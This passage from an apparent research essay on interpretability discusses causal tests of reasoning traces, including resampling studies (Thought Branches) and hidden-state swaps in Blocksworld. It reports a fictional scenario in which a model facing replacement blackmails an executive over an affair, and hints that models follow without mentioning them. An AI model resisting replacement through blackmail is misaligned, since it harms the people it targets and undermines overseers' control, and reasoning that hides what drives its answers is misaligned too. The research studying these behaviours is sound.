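Errors in unedited runs would be better evidence than errors in a swap, which the experimenter introduced. Researchers could look for traces in which the state for "attack" encodes the wrong action and check whether the mistakes in the plan match that error. They could then correct only the action encoded in the state. If the plan became correct, this would support all three criteria in a run where the model made the error by itself.

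A match between a representation and the answer isn't enough to show a functional role, because the representation may justify the answer without having caused it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a person who remembers what 4 + 7 is and then, on request, writes out steps that justify the answer but didn't produce it. Similarly, a hidden state late in a trace could justify a decision the model had already made.

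A model can also use content that doesn't help it. In the gardening version of Mystery Blocksworld, the ordinary meaning of "harvest" may have interfered with its role in the puzzle. If so, the model used that meaning and did worse because of it. To show that content helps, experimenters have to remove it from otherwise normal runs and find that accuracy falls more than after an equally disruptive removal of something else.

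### Resampling the text

One way to avoid unnatural edits is to have the model generate the alternatives. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) cut a trace off before a chosen sentence and have the model continue from there many times. They then compare the outcomes of continuations that begin with different sentences.

Every continuation starts from the same text, so random sampling decides which sentence comes next. This works like a randomised experiment. The model could plausibly have written each sentence at that point, so the sentences don't conflict with the context the way an edited number does.

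Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which a model that runs a company's email learns that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. In some traces, the model ends up blackmailing him. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote some of the sentences themselves, took others from different traces, and got the rest by resampling at the same point.

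The handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some of the intended meanings they reduced blackmail by up to 100%. The text immediately after the insertion showed no effect of the sentence in 11.4% of cases with resampled sentences, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% with handwritten or borrowed ones.

Part of this advantage could come from what else the sentences say. A resampled sentence that expresses doubt may also propose a different plan, which a handwritten one might not do. Matching the sentences on all other content would separate the benefit of a natural sentence from the effect of its additional content.

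A model may also write a removed idea again later, just as it can rebuild a hidden state. Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea stayed out of the trace and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed the outcomes, while removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

The result for plans is less secure than the result for self-preservation statements. Macar and colleagues measured a sentence's effect using only continuations in which no similar sentence appeared later. A trace that ends in blackmail usually contains a plan for it, so this selection favours traces without blackmail even if the original sentence had no influence. The same selection could have exaggerated the effect of self-preservation statements, but that effect was still negligible.

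Resampling can also test whether an influence passes through the text, without a transplant of hidden states. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and chose traces that never mentioned the hint. They copied the first few sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with longer portions of the trace. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they copied more text, with no single decisive sentence. The text therefore carried much of the hint's influence.

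The method takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations per sentence means 10,000 continuations for a trace of 100 sentences. It also can't test an idea that the model would almost never write at a given point in the trace. And because it varies words, it doesn't show which hidden states the model used to produce or read them.

Resampling could still improve injections by providing better donor states. In Blocksworld, researchers could continue one unfinished trace many times and find one continuation that interprets "attack" correctly and another that doesn't. They could then swap the states for that word between the two. Both states would come from the same puzzle and almost the same context, so the swap would change much less than injecting a vector averaged over other puzzles. If each plan followed the swapped-in interpretation, including the wrong one, general disturbance or a switch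 in reasoning style would not easily explain the result.
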